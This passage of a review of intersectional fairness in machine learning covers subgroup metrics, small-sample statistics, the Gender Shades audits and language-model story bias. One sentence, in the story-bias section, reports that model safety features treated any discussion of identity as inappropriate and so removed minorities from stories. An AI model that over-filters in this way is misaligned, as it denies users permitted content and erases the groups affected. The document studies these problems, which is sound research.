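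Foulds and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for exceeding a target value of ε. On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.6%, and ε fell from 0.90 to 0.21, just inside the 80% rule. The method worked less well on census data, where the task was to predict who earned at least $50,000. A model aimed at the 80% rule had an ε of 0.38 when the researchers averaged its predicted probabilities, but 1.68 when they counted its yes-or-no decisions, which means one subgroup was more than five times as likely as another to receive one of the two answers.

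Their test requires similar outcomes across groups. They justify this by assuming that groups do not differ much in potential and that oppression accounts for most differences in measured merit. They contrast this with infra-marginality, the view that such differences are usually legitimate. For people who hold that view, they offer a milder measure of how far a model's ε exceeds that of its training data. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* describes an extension by Morina and colleagues that applies the ratio to error rates.

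In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), two of whom helped invent differential fairness, try to leave the choice to stakeholders, who assign weights to eight metrics. Some of these metrics assume that group differences are legitimate, and others assume that they are unjust. This approach makes the political disagreement explicit, but someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. A weighted average is also an odd compromise between people who think each other's metric measures the wrong thing.

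### The worst-off subgroup

Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, suggest a simpler measure. An auditor calculates any familiar metric for every subgroup and divides the smallest value by the largest. A ratio of 1 means the metric is equal across subgroups. They tested the measure on a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. The table gives the model's false negative rates, meaning the share of passing students it predicted would fail.

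| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Black | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| White | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| All | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Women as a whole do better than men, but Black women do worse than white men. Black men do worst, and an analyst who assumed that disadvantages of race and sex always add up would have missed this. The ratio of the smallest rate to the largest is about 0.04, but this figure is fragile. The smallest rate is for Asian women, and its unrounded value is what one mistake among 417 people would produce. If that is how it arose, one more mistake would have doubled the ratio.

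A ratio can also improve without anyone benefiting. If a model accepts 60% of one subgroup and 30% of another, the developer can equalize the rates by cutting the first to 30%. This would not count as an improvement under max-min fairness, which aims to make the result for the worst-off subgroup as good as possible. Mirsch and colleagues credit the approach to Ghosh and colleagues, who cite John Rawls as an inspiration. However, the paper by Ghosh and colleagues offers a way to measure disparities, not a method for training models.

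### Ten people in each group

All of these methods run short of data as the number of attributes grows. If an auditor has 10,000 records and ten two-valued attributes, the 1,024 combinations average just under ten people each. Real populations are uneven, so many combinations would have one member or none.

Suppose every group has exactly ten people and the model accepts each person with a probability of one half. By chance, it will accept two or fewer people in about 56 of the groups. There is also an 86% chance that it will accept everyone or no one in at least one group. In that case ε is infinite, and the auditor would report the worst possible result even though the model treats every group the same.

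Foulds and colleagues deal with infinite values by smoothing, or adding a small number to each count. If they add one, a group with no acceptances among four applicants gets an estimated rate of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17%. The smaller the group, the more the added numbers affect its estimate.

In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes choosing a statistical method based on group size. For large groups, Ferrara uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between two groups by its standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. For small groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian inference, which combines the records with a prior assumption to give a range of plausible rates.

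Ferrara reports that audits with a fixed threshold often raise false alarms about small groups and miss disparities between large ones. Both errors are easy to reproduce. If a model accepts 50% of one group of 10,000 people and 42% of another of the same size, the ratio is 0.84, which passes the 80% rule, even though the gap is about 11 standard errors and too large to attribute to chance. If the model accepts three people in a group of ten and 50% of everyone else, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule. But a result that low would occur about 17% of the time even if the small group's true rate were also 50%. If every rate was considered equally plausible beforehand, the result shows only that the group's true rate is probably between 11% and 61%.

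The thesis also calculates the smallest disparity that an audit can detect in a group of a given size. Ferrara calls the range below that limit a "no-power zone", where the data cannot count against the hypothesis that the model is fair. With acceptance rates near 50%, a gap between two groups of 100 people must be about 14 percentage points to be significant in a Wald test, compared with about 4 points for two groups of 1,000.

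Testing many groups requires even stronger evidence. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across 1,024 tests can, under the simplest correction, accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20,000 times. An even-handed model would reject all ten members of a group about once in 1,000 times, so rejecting all ten would not count as evidence of unfairness. With better statistics, the auditor can identify which groups are too small to judge, but cannot show that the model treats them fairly. The plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* faced the same problem when she had to prove her case from the few Black women in supervisory posts.

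### Who decides which groups count

Critics object to the choice of groups as well as to the arithmetic. As Mirsch and colleagues report, the philosopher Youjin Kong argued in 2022 that designers of subgroup metrics must either keep dividing groups without end, from women to Black women to disabled Black women, or stop at some combination without a principled reason for stopping there.

Kearns and colleagues partly answer the question of when to stop dividing people into ever smaller groups. They stop where the rules that define the groups become too complicated for the amount of data, which is a principled limit on what anyone can learn from the records but not a moral one. Employers may mistreat a group that takes five attributes to describe, while many groups that take only one have no grievance. Someone who knows a workplace's history can often say which combinations deserve attention,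 and therefore where to stop, but that knowledge has to come from outside the formula.

Kong also objects that the metrics detach categories from power. A program treats "Black" and "white" as two labels of the same type, and would give the same result if someone swapped them. Kong holds that colonialism, racism and sexism made these categories matter, and cites Young's criticism of distributive theories of justice. Kong describes the formulas accurately. In the four-group example, the metrics would rate the exclusion of white women and of Black men as equally unfair, and an analyst would need history to say whether the two exclusions had the same causes or called for the same remedy. Still, both groups would have good reason to complain, and a symmetrical test detects both exclusions.

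The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich and colleagues object to leaving small groups out, because the smallest groups often suffer the gravest injustices. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra moral weight to benefits for people who are worse off, these groups should therefore get more attention. Foulds and colleagues concede that weighting groups by size has a possible utilitarian defence, since helping a large group may do more good in total. Choosing between subgroup fairness and max-min fairness therefore involves a moral judgement about how much weight to give different people's welfare, even if the engineer who chooses hasn't thought about ethics.

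Himmelreich and colleagues add that some metrics create perverse incentives. Differential fairness, for example, compares only groups that appear in the data, so a company with no records of disabled Black women leaves them out of its score. If it then collects five such records and finds that its model rejects all five people, its unsmoothed ε becomes infinite, which is a worse score than it had without the records. Companies can also game a metric by making predictions they know to be wrong, such as rejecting good applicants from a favoured group to narrow the gap. A regulator could reduce the incentive to avoid collecting data by requiring companies to list the groups they have too little data to test.

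In 2020, Alex Hanna and colleagues questioned the demographic categories used in datasets. According to Mirsch and colleagues, Hanna's team showed that these labels come from bureaucratic sources such as censuses, medical codes and the surveys that online platforms use. A column headed "race" may record what people call themselves, what an official thought they looked like, or the closest option on a form. Different studies need different measures. A study of how recruiters react to job applicants needs to know how recruiters perceive the applicants' race, while a study of family wealth may need to know people's ancestry.

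Inaccurate group labels also distort the results. Suppose the true acceptance rates of two equally large groups are 60% and 30%, and the records place a fifth of each group in the other. The recorded rates are then 54% and 36%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, and ε from 0.69 to 0.41, although nobody's treatment has changed. Ghosh and colleagues note a related weakness in their own method, which cannot represent partial membership, such as that of a person who identifies as multiracial.

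### Ten requirements and what anyone could test

Mirsch and colleagues extend Green's idea of substantive fairness to intersectionality and set out ten desiderata for people who build or assess algorithms. They describe these as minimum requirements that invite reflection rather than a checklist, but a regulator or customer would still want to know whether a company had met them. The table suggests what an outsider could examine for each one.

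| Desideratum | What an outsider could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question the assumed neutrality of decisions | Whether mentioning skills gained through unpaid care changes a CV's score | Whether those skills should count |
| 2. Make positionality explicit | Whether the documentation includes a statement | Whether the statement is candid |
| 3. Use precise language and name oppression | The wording of the documentation | Whether "racism" or "bias" fits the case |
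| 4. Question the meaning of social categories | Whether results change when people choose their own categories | Which categories suit the purpose |
| 5. Do not weigh or order oppressions | Which groups the company tested | Whether its choice amounts to a ranking |
| 6. Map structures of power | Whether the map identifies who owns the data and who set the rules | Whether the map is right |
| 7. Recognise that small changes can have large and unequal effects | What happens to each group after a threshold moves | Which effects matter most |
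| 8. Align purpose with context and impact | Whether the training data resemble the people affected, and whether the system achieved its goal | Whether to use an algorithm at all |
| 9. Consider privilege as well as disadvantage | Whether the model overrates members of dominant groups | Whether their advantage is unearned |
| 10. Recognise the potential of algorithms beyond critique | Whether the people it was meant to help are better off | What a just change would be |

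The demand to follow the effects of small changes is the easiest to test, and it has already proved useful. Mirsch and colleagues cite an evaluation of how places on a labour market programme were allocated. The allocation was fair by the chosen criteria, but unemployment did not fall afterwards because the model had underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment. The evaluators modelled how people would have fared in other circumstances, which revealed a problem that a test of the allocation decision alone would have missed.

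An auditor can test for privilege with equally ordinary methods. Mirsch and colleagues suggest measuring how often a model predicts success for members of dominant groups who then fail. Another test is to remove features that mainly benefit those groups and see how much the results change. An auditor can't tell from the numbers alone whether a feature reflects privilege or real skill. As Mirsch and colleagues point out, fluency in German may be a genuine requirement for one job and a pretext for excluding migrants from another.

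Documentation requirements are easy to verify, but they are also easy to satisfy without changing anything else. A company can publish a positionality statement, replace the word "bias" with "oppression", and attach a diagram of the institutions involved. Mirsch and colleagues reasonably share Hampton's objection to the word "bias", but an engineer who adopts a better word still doesn't know which part of the system to repair. A company might also be more willing to change its vocabulary than its product.

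The rule against ordering oppressions is the hardest to apply, because an auditor who has time to test only 20 groups has to choose which ones. Mirsch and colleagues object to choosing by the amount of data available, and recommend starting with the people whom existing assessments have most often silenced or excluded. This is sensible advice, but an auditor who follows it is still deciding who comes first. They reply that starting with someone's situation does not imply that their oppression is more fundamental than anyone else's. That distinction holds in theory, but it may not comfort people whose groups are not tested.

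Two of the desiderata depend almost entirely on political and moral argument. Mirsch and colleagues say that declining to use an algorithm is sometimes the right choice when the harm comes from the society around it. No test can settle whether an institution should do so, or what algorithms should help to change. They mention a proposal for pretrial risk scores that deliberately improve Black defendants' access to justice. Such scores would give up calibration for a purpose that some people consider overdue and others consider discriminatory. Mirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are often complex and costly to put into practice, and call for feasibility studies.

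### Harms that subgroup metrics find

Defenders of subgroup metrics can accept much of this criticism and still claim that a formula helps to find people whom a system treats badly, even if it does not capture intersectionality. The law school results support this claim. A comparison by sex suggested that women had the advantage, but the subgroup figures showed that the model wrongly predicted failure for Black women at more than twice the rate for white men. Explaining that disparity would probably require a theory of power, but measuring the error rates was enough to find it.

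The metrics are also useful for checking attempts to make models fairer. Mirsch and colleagues cite a comparison of eleven methods in which helping one group could harm groups the method did not address, even when overall accuracy held steady. An engineer who tested only the first group would miss this harm. Mirsch and colleagues call formal work invaluable to the debate about fairness, and their proposals for auditing include subgroup comparisons alongside case studies.

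The critics are right that a good score proves much less than a bad one. A large gap in a large subgroup is evidence that something has gone wrong, even if one disputes the categories, while a small gap shows only that no problem turned up in the groups that somebody chose, labelled in a certain way and had enough records to assess. Some researchers have nonetheless equated better subgroup scores with social justice, according to a literature review by Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues.

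When a group is too small for statistical tests to reliably detect unfair treatment, auditors can still examine individual cases. If a lender's model has rejected all eight disabled Black women who applied, no statistical test will settle whether it treats them unfairly as a group. But a loan officer can read the eight files in an afternoon, call the applicants, and find out whether the model was wrong about any of them.

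## Audits of systems in use

Auditors test a working system by sending it cases they have chosen, such as photographs or requests for a story, and comparing the results for different groups of people. They usually do this without seeing the code or the training data. If they choose the cases well, they can show that a product works worse for one group than for another. They need other evidence to find the cause of the gap or its effect on people's lives. Error rates also can't settle the moral question of whether the product should exist at all.

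### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini began the field's best-known audit in 2016 as a master's student at MIT, after having trouble with face detection software herself. The resulting paper, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a suitable set of faces. IJB-A, released by a US government institute, contained 500 people, of whom only 22 were darker-skinned women. A product could fail on all 22 and still score above 95%. Adience, another common test set, was 86% lighter-skinned people. They therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, their websites had portraits that anyone could reuse, and the populations of the African and European countries are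 near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the portraits by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and cover people with very different skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. The two researchers and a third person assigned each face one of the six types, and a dermatologist gave the definitive label. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, which reduced the effect of labels that were off by one type. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only two gender categories because the products did, though they called this view of gender reductionist.

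In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group that the software assigned to the wrong gender.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

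IBM's software misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women as men, and about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men as a woman. All three products made more errors on darker-skinned women than the separate effects of skin type and gender would predict. With Face++, darker skin made no difference for men, and among lighter-skinned people the error rate was about five percentage points higher for women than for men. Adding these two effects predicts an error rate of about 6% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was nearly six times that. The gap was also large for the other two products.

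The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 portraits had consistent lighting and poses. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's software misclassifying 23.8% of darker women and nobody in the other groups. The South African parliament had only about 27 lighter women, so an error rate of zero for them means little, but the check makes it unlikely that photo quality explained the whole gap.

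Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* did not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. They suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data, which the companies did not describe. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) reports a later finding by Muthukumar and colleagues that skin type did not predict whether such software classified a face's gender correctly, while the lips, eyes and cheeks did. This raises the possibility that the software had learned to use make-up as a cue.

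### The companies respond

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the error rates for darker women.

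| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Overall error rates at the three named companies also fell, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so helping the worst-served group did not make the products worse for everyone else. Microsoft's new version made very few mistakes on the same portraits, so any flaws in the photographs had not made the task impossible.

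The comparison suggests that naming a company publicly makes it act. Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had named, did about as badly in 2018 as the others had a year earlier. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for these two companies, so they could not tell how fast either was improving. Good intentions were evidently not enough, since Kairos's product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women even though its founder had publicly taken up the findings and described a personal connection to the issue as a minority founder in the industry. The new versions may also have done better on portraits of politicians than on other photographs.

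IBM disputed the remaining error rate of 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found for darker women, and reported 3.5% from its own version of the test. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. IBM's figure is therefore misleading for customers who don't also discard the less confident answers.

*Gender Shades* tested software that classifies faces by gender, but the New York Times reported it under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Facial recognition matches a face to an identity, and a product can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Better evidence for the headline came in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were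 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rate. Those figures are now seven years old, and finding out how a current product performs requires testing it.

### Accuracy and surveillance

The obvious way to improve the software's performance on darker skin is to train it on more photographs of people with darker skin, but some critics object to this remedy because of how the photographs may be obtained. After the audit, IBM compiled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but the people in the pictures had never agreed to help train facial recognition software.

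More accurate software is also more useful for watching people, which is one side of the double bind that Hampton described. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and to run face recognition searches on them. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches a year in Black neighbourhoods and 5% of them point to the wrong person, putting 50 people under false suspicion. If a new version cuts the error rate to 1% and the force trusts it enough to run 10,000 searches, 100 people a year come under false suspicion. The police also correctly identify 9,900 others, including some who were only walking to a protest or a clinic.

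A defender can reply that police forces already use the software, and that an innocent person is better off if it works. This is true as long as the number of searches stays the same. When the American Civil Liberties Union criticised its product, Amazon argued more broadly that people's lives would be worse if society outlawed new technologies because somebody might abuse them. That is a reason to examine particular uses, but it does not show that police searches are acceptable.

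The audit helped people who wanted less of the technology as well as people who wanted it to work better, and civil rights groups cited it in campaigns against sales to the police. The Algorithmic Justice League says in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that the major companies tested during the project all made some commitment to stop such sales. This is true of the three large American companies, although their commitments differed. IBM left the market, Amazon announced a pause of at least a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law. All three acted in June 2020, more than two years after the audit and during the protests over George Floyd's murder, so the audit was at most one of their reasons.

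### Software that infers gender

Buolamwini and Gebru asked whether software guesses gender equally well for everyone, while other researchers doubt that it should guess gender at all. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven prominent journals and conference series. Fifty-five treated gender as having exactly two categories, 42 treated it as something that cannot change, and 35 treated it as something visible in the body. Most of the remaining papers did not discuss these questions. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a photograph tagged as female showed a man in a wig, and did not consider that the person might be trans.

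Keyes also read 12 papers in which researchers used such software as a tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned trans people or any limit to how the software defined gender. One team compared the software's results with the words people used for themselves on Twitter, such as "wife" or "dad". The two matched for 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men, which other researchers took as evidence that the software was reliable.

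The counts depend on the reading of one researcher, Keyes, who discloses being trans so that readers can take it into account. They also describe what engineers wrote, which may differ from what companies built. Several of the papers suggest using gender recognition to control access to toilets and changing rooms, with an alert to staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters. If the system misclassified a trans woman, she could face a guard or a police officer. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes a friendlier use in Berlin, where some ticket machines used gender recognition to give women a discount on International Women's Day, though a woman misclassified as a man would have paid full price.

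Keyes argues that errors amount to discrimination when they fall mainly on one group, even though engineers might answer that trans people are a small part of the population and that every algorithm makes some mistakes. Trans people also meet the same mistake in many other places, from medical records to identity documents, so even a small error rate adds to a large total.

Scheuerman and colleagues examined ten commercial image analysis services, eight of which classified gender. All eight used two categories, which seven called male and female. The eighth, Clarifai, used "masculine" and "feminine" and described them as a matter of appearance. The researchers then ran 2,450 Instagram photographs through five services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures: man, woman, trans man, trans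 woman, non-binary, genderqueer and agender.

The gender classifiers were consistently less accurate for trans men and trans women, and they misclassified every non-binary person because they could only answer male or female. Non-binary people made up 1,050 of the photographs, or 43% of the set. Their misclassification was certain before the test, but the lower accuracy for trans men and trans women could only be found by testing. It appeared even though the researchers had made the task easier by removing blurred, filtered and partly hidden faces. However, people who label themselves publicly on Instagram may look different from other trans people, so the results may not carry over exactly to an airport queue.

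The services also hid how uncertain their classifications were. Clarifai rated a young woman standing beside a statue as 50.0002% likely to be feminine. An app that requested only the more likely category would have received the same label as for a face rated almost certain to be feminine.

The University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that the researchers wanted companies to drop gender and describe what is visible, with labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". IBM and Microsoft went further. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, IBM no longer makes any face analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier. Microsoft also planned to withdraw features for age, emotion, hair and make-up, the last two of which the researchers had proposed as substitutes for gender.

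These withdrawals leave auditors in an odd position, because Buolamwini and Gebru could find the gap for darker women only by sorting 1,270 people into two genders by name and face, and Keyes objects to software doing the same. The difference in purpose justifies treating the two cases differently. A researcher studying how a product treats people whom others see as women needs to record perceived gender, and nobody is denied access to a toilet because of the label. The original audit is also hard to repeat, because European privacy law now protects many of the portraits and the League has stopped distributing them, though it has released the products' 2017 outputs.

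### Half a million stories

Many researchers who audit language models name an identity in the prompt, with openings such as "The Black woman works as a". Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, left identities out to see which ones the models would supply. They asked five models for very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. Half of their 100 prompts involved no difference in power, such as one about a student who excels in science. The other half put one character in a stronger position, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each prompt, for a total of 500,000.

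The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names, using the voter records of 27 million people in Florida. About 72% of the voters called Maria are Latino, so each Maria in a story counts as 0.72 of a Latino character. They then calculated two ratios for each group:

Representation ratio = the group's share of characters ÷ its share of the US population

Subordination ratio = the group's share of weaker characters ÷ its share of stronger characters

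In the prompts with no power difference, white characters had a median representation ratio of 1.25 to 1.34, depending on the setting. The ratio was between 0.22 and 0.66 for every other race, and 0.10 for non-binary people. Some of the missing groups did appear in stories that included a character who needed help. Across the five models, characters named Maria were the star student 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times (18% of all struggling students), while characters named Sarah were the star 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times.

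Analyzing race and gender together changed the results, including the median subordination ratios for Asian characters. A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role.

| | School | Work | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.45 | 3.75 | 2.18 |
| Asian men | 7.70 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Male Asian characters mostly struggle at school and female Asian characters at work, a difference that an average for all Asian characters would hide. The school figure for Asian women is probably too low. Each Sarah counts as a small fraction of an Asian woman because a few of Florida's Sarahs are Asian. There are so many Sarahs among the star students that they can outweigh characters with distinctively Asian names. When Shieh and colleagues took the median over a series of increasingly distinctive names, ChatGPT 4's ratio for Asian women at school was 173.

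Ratios of that size also need care because a small change in the lower count can alter them greatly. *Laissez-Faire Harms*, a 2025 summary of the study, reports that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. Two more stories with Juan as the star student would have cut the ratio from 1,380 to 460. The direction of the result is clear, but the headline claim that some groups are "thousands of times" more likely to appear in the weaker role is much less stable than the counts behind it.

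The prompts may also have contributed. In the researchers' examples, the stronger character comes first and is the only one described as American. This might lead a model to write the other character as someone from abroad, and many of the stories fit that reading: Maria has just moved from Mexico, Ahmed is from Cairo and Priya is a new employee from India. The wording would then be a partial cause, but the models still named the American character Sarah or John. Rewriting the prompts so that the American needs the help would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

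Shieh and colleagues collected the stories between August and November 2023, and the companies have since replaced all five models. The study's figures are therefore evidence of how such systems can behave, but not of how today's products do.

Researchers have used other designs to get closer to a cause. *Who is feared and who is protected?* compares how one model writes, in several languages, about male and female migrants in otherwise identical scenarios. A consistent difference must then come from the gender cue, although the comparison cannot show what in the training taught the model to respond to it. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund closely read stories in Swedish and English and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default, and that safety features could treat any discussion of identity as inappropriate. Features meant to protect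 minorities might therefore remove them from stories.

### What readers do with the output

Shieh and colleagues argue that stories like these harm readers, and cite psychological research in which stereotypes lowered people's self-esteem or test performance, but they did not show the stories to any readers. Standard tests of bias have the same limitation. *Bias in AI systems* takes its figures from a benchmark of 350,000 prompts and responses, for which five American raters judged how stereotyped each response was. The review notes that such scores measure how often people perceive a stereotype, not harm.

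When people repeat claims about bias, they often lose the distinction between a model's output and its effects. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood* cites a UNESCO report that found language models linking women with "home", "family" and "children", and men with "business", "income" and "careers". This finding is about word associations in the models' output. It would support a claim that models repeat a stereotype, but a claim that AI is keeping women out of business would need evidence about employers or women's choices.

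*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment in which people judged characters with the help of descriptions from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Stereotyped descriptions made people's judgements more stereotyped than they were without help. Neutral descriptions removed the bias, and descriptions that went against the stereotype reversed it. The experiment shows that a model's wording can influence people, but not how much it does so in ordinary use, because the task was artificial and the researchers had instructed the model to produce each kind of description.

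It also matters whether a model is worse than what people would otherwise read. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* covers more than 30,000 descriptions of 240 social groups from the language models Ernie and Qwen and from the search engine Baidu's suggestions, which reflect what people have typed. The models' descriptions were much more varied than Baidu's. Someone who switched from Baidu to one of the models might therefore see a wider range of views about a group, even if some of the model's descriptions were offensive.

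### Fair to the world as it is

In *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) count a search system as fair if it accurately reflects how genders are distributed in the real world and does not add to existing bias. Most feminist scholars would reject this standard, which Urchs and colleagues call bias-preserving, a term they take from Sandra Wachter and colleagues. Equalized odds is also bias-preserving, because it treats the recorded outcomes as correct. A bias-transforming standard would instead require a system to make up for inequality in the world. Urchs and colleagues object that this requires describing an ideal world, which cultures disagree about and nobody has data on.

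The researchers applied their standard to 1,382 German professors, mostly of computer science and social work, and sorted the first 100 Google results for each name. Women's links ranked about as high as men's, and slightly higher in some categories, but men had more links overall. The researchers also tested publication databases, but of the 48,541 publications they retrieved, they could match only 44 to the 80 professors in their sample. They concluded that there was no overt discrimination, but that the systems still fell short of their standard by amplifying small differences.

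The difference in links may have little to do with gender. Half of the men in the Google test worked at traditional universities, compared with 8% of the women. The rest taught at universities of applied sciences, which do less theoretical research and have less prestige. Nearly three-quarters of the women taught social work at these institutions, compared with a quarter of the men. Comparing all the men with all the women therefore mixes gender with workplace and subject. The gender labels are also uncertain, since a student assigned them from names and profile pictures and never used the "unknown" option.

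Suppose the gap remained after a fairer comparison. In the smaller sample, men generally reported more publications. If the web contains more pages about men because they publish more, then Google's results reflect the world accurately and meet the bias-preserving standard. A feminist scholar would ask why men publish more. If the reason is that women do more teaching at work and more care at home, the results fail this scholar's standard because they pass that disadvantage on. Journalists looking for an expert find the men more easily, the men become better known, and the gap grows.

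Urchs and colleagues also reached an unfavourable verdict, but they did so by comparing Google's results with university pages. Women were slightly more likely than men to have a CV and a list of publications on their page, so one might expect them to be at least as visible in the results. Google's results look distorted by this standard, but they may look accurate when compared with the number of publications. An auditor who only wants results to match the world as it is therefore still has to choose which part of it to measure.

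The stories that Shieh and colleagues collected raise the same difficulty. Their representation ratio is bias-preserving, because a model gets a perfect score by matching the census, whereas a perfect subordination ratio requires equal roles whatever happens in real life. The man was in the stronger financial position in 66% of the 14,282 stories in which a man and a woman in a relationship had unequal finances. If men earn more in about two-thirds of real couples with unequal incomes, the model is accurate, but its stories still present women to thousands of readers as normally dependent on men for money.

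Urchs and colleagues are right that nobody has data from an ideal world. Critics can still say without it that journalists should hear about more female computer scientists, or that stories should contain more women who pay the bill. But critics will eventually have to say how many more, and engineers can get a number from the census but not from feminist theory.

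## Studies of researchers and developers

Critics of fairness research often make claims about the people who do it, for example that computer scientists reduce intersectionality to a list of subgroups or study bias without defining it. Several teams have tested such claims by reading large numbers of papers and recording what each one contains. Others have interviewed developers or held workshops with them, because published papers contain little information about the deadlines and budgets behind a product.

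### How fairness papers use intersectionality

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning". From 75 relevant results, they selected 30 that had appeared in AI journals, conferences and books. They checked each paper against six themes that Collins and Bilge treat as central to intersectionality, using three or four questions per theme. A paper counted as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

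| Theme | An answer that was enough to count | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Considering overlapping categories, such as Black women | 97% |
| Social justice | Stating a commitment to social justice | 83% |
| Social inequality | Acknowledging what the work implies for inequality | 83% |
| Relationality | Discussing how groups or structures relate to each other | 60% |
| Social context | Naming the researchers' own social context | 57% |
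| Power | Mentioning power | 53% |

The order of these results supports the critics, but the percentages depend heavily on the questions asked. Any paper that tests a model on Black women automatically meets the criterion for complexity, and a search for "intersectionality" mostly finds such papers. A single mention of power was enough to meet the criterion for power. Ovalle and colleagues point to an article on differential fairness that mentions "interlocking systems of power" in its abstract and does not discuss them again. The share of papers that actually analyse power is probably well below 53%. When papers had to address three questions, the share that met the criterion for relationality fell from 60% to 7%, or two papers.

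Three coders read 11 of the papers, and on average all three agreed on 83% of the themes. If they had answered yes or no at random, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. For the other 19 papers, one coder's opinion could be enough.

Some of the finer comparisons rest on very few papers. Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 14 engaged with power, compared with two of the eight that cited none. Ovalle and colleagues also report that no engineering papers engaged with power, context, relationality or inequality, but they classed 11 papers as engineering, including the one that mentions power in its abstract. The claim appears to cover only the one paper they classed solely as engineering.

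Researchers also disagree about how to describe *Gender Shades*. Ovalle and colleagues call it a study of intersecting subgroups and criticise researchers who cite it as a work on intersectionality. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, present the audit as research that started from the social context and looked beyond error rates. Both descriptions are defensible, since Buolamwini and Gebru measured subgroups and also discussed how the police use face recognition.

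Ovalle and colleagues disclose that the investigators are all trans people of colour, and say this probably made them more alert to some discussions of power, such as one about airport security. They also published their coding decisions. Both steps are practical ways to meet Harding's demand for strong objectivity, because a sceptic can see where the coders' position might have affected the coding and recode the papers.

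### Harm, bias and gender

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, reviews four years of papers from FAccT and from AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The researchers recorded whether each paper dealt with concrete uses or people's experiences, and how directly it discussed the people AI harms. They rated most papers "agnostic" or "weak", meaning that the papers did not mention such harms or only implied them. FAccT papers did somewhat better. They consistently named affected groups, and most papers at the first FAccT conference were concrete, while most at the first AIES were abstract.

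This coding scheme measures what a paper discusses, which may differ from what the paper is useful for. A theorem about calibration may later help an auditor expose unfair lending, even if the paper never mentions the people harmed. Still, the pattern fits another four-year review of FAccT. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) quotes that review as finding that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance.

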